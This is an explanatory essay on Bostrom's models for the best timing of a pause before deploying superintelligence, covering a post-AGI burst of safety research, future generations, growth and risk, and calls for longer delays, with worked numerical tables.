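For people now alive, the best wait is short when safety progress is either slow or fast, and longest when progress lowers the risk by about 8% a year. At 2% a year, waiting one year lowers the risk from 50% to 49%, but 2.5% of people die in the meantime, and an immediate launch would have saved half of them. At 90% a year, most of the reduction in risk happens within two years.

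Neither model connects r to what AI can do, so in both it makes no difference whether a delay comes long before AGI or just before launch.

### A burst of progress after AGI

Bostrom's multiphase model drops that assumption. Phase 1 runs from now until someone has a system that could be deployed as full AGI. Phase 2 is a deliberate pause before large-scale deployment. During Phase 1, researchers have only theories and weaker systems to work with. In Phase 2, they have the real system and can run it in a closed environment, look for failures while slowly raising its capabilities, build oversight into it, and use it to help with the research.

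Bostrom expects this to produce a "safety windfall" that soon runs out, because researchers solve the easiest problems first. He therefore divides the pause into four subphases. The first, 2a, lasts weeks to months and brings very rapid progress. In 2b, which lasts about a year, researchers have fixed the obvious problems but still gain a lot from the new system and its help. In 2c, progress returns to roughly its old pace for several years, as harder problems cancel out the advantage of having the system. The last, 2d, is an indefinite period of slow, fundamental research.

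The next table uses the rates from one of the eight scenarios in the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. It follows a system whose risk is 50% when it first becomes available.

| Subphase | Length | Yearly fall in risk | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 0.3 years | 70% | 35% |
| 2b | 1 year | 25% | 26% |
| 2c | 5 years | 5% | 20% |
| 2d | Unlimited | 2% | Keeps falling slowly |

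The first 1.3 years of the pause reduce the risk by 24 percentage points, and the next five years reduce it by another six. A short delay lowers the risk by r × p per year, so it does the most good when research is fast and a lot of risk remains, as is the case just after the system becomes available.

With the same rates, and a 5% yearly fall in risk before AGI, one extra year has very different effects at different times:

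| When the extra year comes | Risk without it | Risk with it | Fall, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AGI, with no pause afterwards | 50% | 47.5% | 2.5 |
| As soon as AGI is available | 50% | 28.5% | 21.5 |
| After a pause of 1.3 years | 26.1% | 24.8% | 1.3 |
| After a pause of 6.3 years | 20.2% | 19.8% | 0.4 |

In this scenario, the best pause for people now alive is 3.6 months if the risk starts at 5%, 1.3 years if it starts at 50%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80% or above. Each pause ends exactly when a subphase does, because further waiting suddenly becomes less productive then. The calculation also assumes that life after AGI is twice as good as life now, that people are moderately averse to gambling with their lives, and that they discount future benefits by 3% a year.

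The same reasoning applies if safety research speeds up gradually instead of jumping when AGI becomes available. Someone who could hold AI at one capability level for an extra year should choose the level where safety research reduces risk fastest, as long as systems at that level aren't too dangerous themselves.

### Does this justify reaching AGI sooner?

Bostrom sums up his practical conclusion as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his scenarios, people who could choose the length of both phases would shorten Phase 1 and then pause.

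Much of the case for hurrying has nothing to do with safety. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers a scenario in which AGI is 20 years away, launching today would carry a 50% risk, and the risk falls by 5% a year until AGI is available. If nobody can bring AGI forward, the best plan is to pause for 11 months once it arrives and launch at a risk of about 10%. If people can bring it forward without limit, the best plan is to build it at once, pause for 1.3 years and launch at a risk of 26%. The higher risk is worth taking in this model largely because about 40% of the people now alive would die during the 20-year wait.

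For safety alone, the case is much narrower. Suppose the launch date is fixed at five years from now. The risk is 39% if AGI becomes available only on that date, but 22% if it becomes available 1.3 years earlier and developers hold it back until launch. Making it available even earlier doesn't reduce the risk further, because in this scenario research in subphase 2c goes no faster than it did before AGI.

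If hurrying AGI also brings the launch date forward, it leaves less time for research. With no pause, the risk is 50% for a launch today and 39% for a launch in five years. A pause of only 11 weeks would make up for losing those five years, which shows how heavily the result depends on the 70% rate in subphase 2a.

### People who don't exist yet

Bostrom counts only the interests of people now alive and leaves future generations to later work. Under this assumption, today's population would lose their remaining lives through extinction, but also by dying of old age before AGI arrives. If future people count too, extinction is far worse than a delay in which one generation dies and another replaces it. The last column of the first table shows roughly how much this changes the best delay. If risk falls by 20% a year, the best delay rises from 7 years to 21, and if risk falls by 2% a year, it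 rises from nothing to more than a century.

A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* tested a milder change by rerunning Bostrom's first model on the assumption that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best delay rose from 8 months to 11 years. When people would give up half their life expectancy, the best delay was at least 28 years in every case. These people would still live for centuries on average if the initial risk was 50% or less, because the model assumes so much extra life.

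Jan Kulveit, another reader, objected that the model leaves out much of what people alive today want, including happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. Others thought the ethical assumption settled the answer before the modelling began. In *full speed ahead*, Häggström describes the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom told his online critics that he wouldn't defend the assumption as the whole truth about ethics, but thought it could be part of a more plausible view.

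Future generations could also lose from a long delay if the world is likely to destroy itself without superintelligence, or if the delay might turn into a permanent ban, so counting future people doesn't always favor waiting longer. If AI risk falls by 20% a year, Binder's rule gives a delay of 21 years when the background risk is 0.1% a year, but 11 years when it is 1%.

The best length for a pause also depends on medical progress. If death rates fell to the post-AGI level as soon as the pause began, the best pause in the scenario with a 50% starting risk would rise from 1.3 to 6.3 years, or to 15 years with a discount rate of 1.5%. Bostrom thinks such a medical breakthrough could postpone the best launch date considerably. One reader complained that Bostrom models AI safety progress in great detail but never estimates how likely this breakthrough is.

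### How sure can anyone be of the burst?

Nobody has measured the four subphases. Bostrom gives reasons to expect rapid progress at first and slower progress later, then chooses numbers to illustrate the idea. In a note to online readers, he advises against fixating on the numbers.

The experiments described earlier somewhat support the general idea, but they provide little evidence that a few months with AGI would remove 30% of the risk of catastrophe. If researchers can't trust the system's help or can't score work on the remaining problems, progress could be no faster than before.

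Someone who plans around a burst of safety progress that never comes will launch too early. If the risk instead falls by a steady 5% a year, a pause of 1.3 years would reduce it from 50% to 47%, rather than to the 26% expected with the burst. The best pause may also be much longer without the burst. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a steady 10% a year, the best pause for people now alive is 8.4 years, compared with 4.1 years if a burst comes before the same steady fall.

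A developer can avoid part of this problem by deciding when to launch as the evidence comes in. Bostrom models this with a safety test each time research has cut the risk by another fifth. A system passes with a probability equal to its chance of being safe, so one with a 20% risk passes four times out of five. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another, it shortens the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk from 15% to 17%, because developers stop waiting once a system seems safe enough. Even these rather uninformative tests improve the expected outcome, but only if the developer is willing to wait when a system fails.

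### Can anyone stop at the last moment?

Extra time is worth most at the stage when the pressure to launch is probably greatest. A company with a working AGI could earn enormous sums from it, and its rivals may be close behind. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use up its lead on extra precautions, because this needs no new regulator and the delay ends when a competitor catches up. But he says that it is unclear who is ahead and that any lead is a matter of months.

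A few months would still be useful if the burst is real. With the rates above, a three-month pause lowers the risk from 50% to 37%. If two developers are level, neither can pause alone without falling behind, so neither gets this benefit. Bostrom suggests that in that case the United States and China might agree to stop large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors to check that the biggest data centres are idle.

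Hurrying towards AGI could make a pause harder to arrange. If it intensifies the race or leaves governments less time to agree on inspections, developers may reach AGI early and launch it immediately. Hurrying could also make a pause easier if it gives a careful developer a longer lead. Bostrom's calculation doesn't show which is more likely, because it assumes a single decision-maker chooses the pause.

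He also lists ways in which a pause could backfire. A pause that comes too early may convince people that pausing is pointless. Development might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, capabilities could jump when it ends. A ban might become permanent, or enforcing it might require oppressive control. One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* replied that several of these describe a failed pause, and that a successful one would also cover chips and algorithms and last until people agreed it was safe to continue. That would prevent a sudden jump, but it would require a much stronger agreement.

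Holding back a finished system also has risks. Bostrom thinks a sharp change in death rates around the arrival of AGI is more likely to be a rise than a fall, because nearly finished systems could help people make biological weapons or provoke a war. If the death rate doubled during the pause, the best pause for a system with an 80% starting risk would shrink from 6.3 to 2.6 years.

### Growth that pays for safety

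Capability progress could also help safety by making people richer. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) study a world where some dangerous technology already exists, so halting technological growth isn't safe. They find that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically above zero and may be high.

Part of the reason is that faster growth means less time at each level of technology. Suppose a period of dangerous technology carries a 1% risk of catastrophe each year (an invented figure). The total risk is 26% if the period lasts 30 years, but 14% if faster growth shortens it to 15, even though the annual risk is the same.

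The other part is wealth. In an earlier version, Aschenbrenner and Trammell (2024) explain that as people get richer, they value an extra dollar of consumption less and the future they could lose more, so they are willing to give up more consumption for safety. Risk can then follow what economists call a Kuznets curve, rising at first as technology becomes more dangerous and falling once society is rich enough to spend heavily on protection. With faster growth, society reaches the safer part of the curve sooner.

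The argument about time works best for dangers that build up year by year. The risk of launching an unsafe AGI is closer to a one-off risk, and reaching AGI sooner doesn't reduce it unless safety research speeds up as well. The 2024 version considers acceleration that is neutral between sectors, which would also speed up safety technology. A boom that goes mainly into AI capabilities isn't neutral, and whether it helps again depends on how much it speeds up safety research relative to capabilities.

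Society may also not have time to get much richer before AGI. If AGI is three years away and the economy grows by 5% a year until then, society will be only 16% richer when it has to decide how much safety to buy. The effect of wealth matters more if AGI is decades away, or if AI makes the economy grow much faster well before AGI.

The wealth argument also assumes that people can turn a wish for safety into policy. In a discussion of an earlier version, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one participant argued that fear of falling behind or being conquered can drive spending on dangerous technology however rich a country is. Two competing AI developers could both be rich enough to slow down and still be afraid to. A reader of *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* doubted that speeding through the dangerous period would help if the peak risk were high enough. This objection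 matters mainly if speed itself raises the peak risk, for example by leaving less time for testing. *existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a detailed critique of Aschenbrenner's original paper, concludes that the paper shouldn't change people's views much.

According to Bostrom's summary, Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) models a planner who decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If more income adds little to an already comfortable society, the society has less reason to keep taking the risk. If AI also saves lives, the planner accepts much more risk in total.

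The two models therefore differ on how growth affects risk. In Jones's model, each year of running the AI adds risk and never makes the AI safer. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's, growth can lower total risk because it helps to produce safety technology and makes people more willing to pay for it. If safety progress depends on capability, Jones's constant yearly risk overstates the danger in later years, but it may be about right for a period in which developers improve AI and neglect safety.

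### Calls for more time

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a far longer delay than Bostrom usually recommends. They call for a global ban on advanced AI with no fixed end date, because they think superintelligence built any time soon would almost certainly kill everyone. Beliefs like these can lead to very long delays in Bostrom's first model. If the initial risk is 99% and falls by 1% a year, people now alive should wait 35 years, and if the risk never falls, they should never launch.

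In 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, joined the calls to pace AI development and asked for "an extra year or two". In the calendar-only models, the timing of those years wouldn't matter much. In the multiphase model, a pause of one or two years just after AGI becomes available is close to the best plan for a system with a 50% risk. The first year would reduce the risk by 21.5 percentage points and the second by another 3.3. The same two years before AGI would reduce it by about five points in total.

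A slowdown that starts now would mostly fall in the less productive period, unless today's systems are already close enough to AGI for the burst to have begun. AI agents can now do some safety research, so safety progress may well be faster than the 5% a year in the example. Slowing capabilities would give researchers longer to work with these agents, but it would make them wait longer for better ones.

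Early time can also be used to prepare for the later pause. Suppose developers would otherwise launch AGI immediately, at a risk of 50%. Raising the chance of a 1.3-year pause by ten percentage points would lower the expected risk by 2.4 points, about as much as a year of research before AGI. A year spent agreeing on inspections and on what would count as a failed safety test could therefore reduce risk as much by making a pause more likely as through the research done that year.
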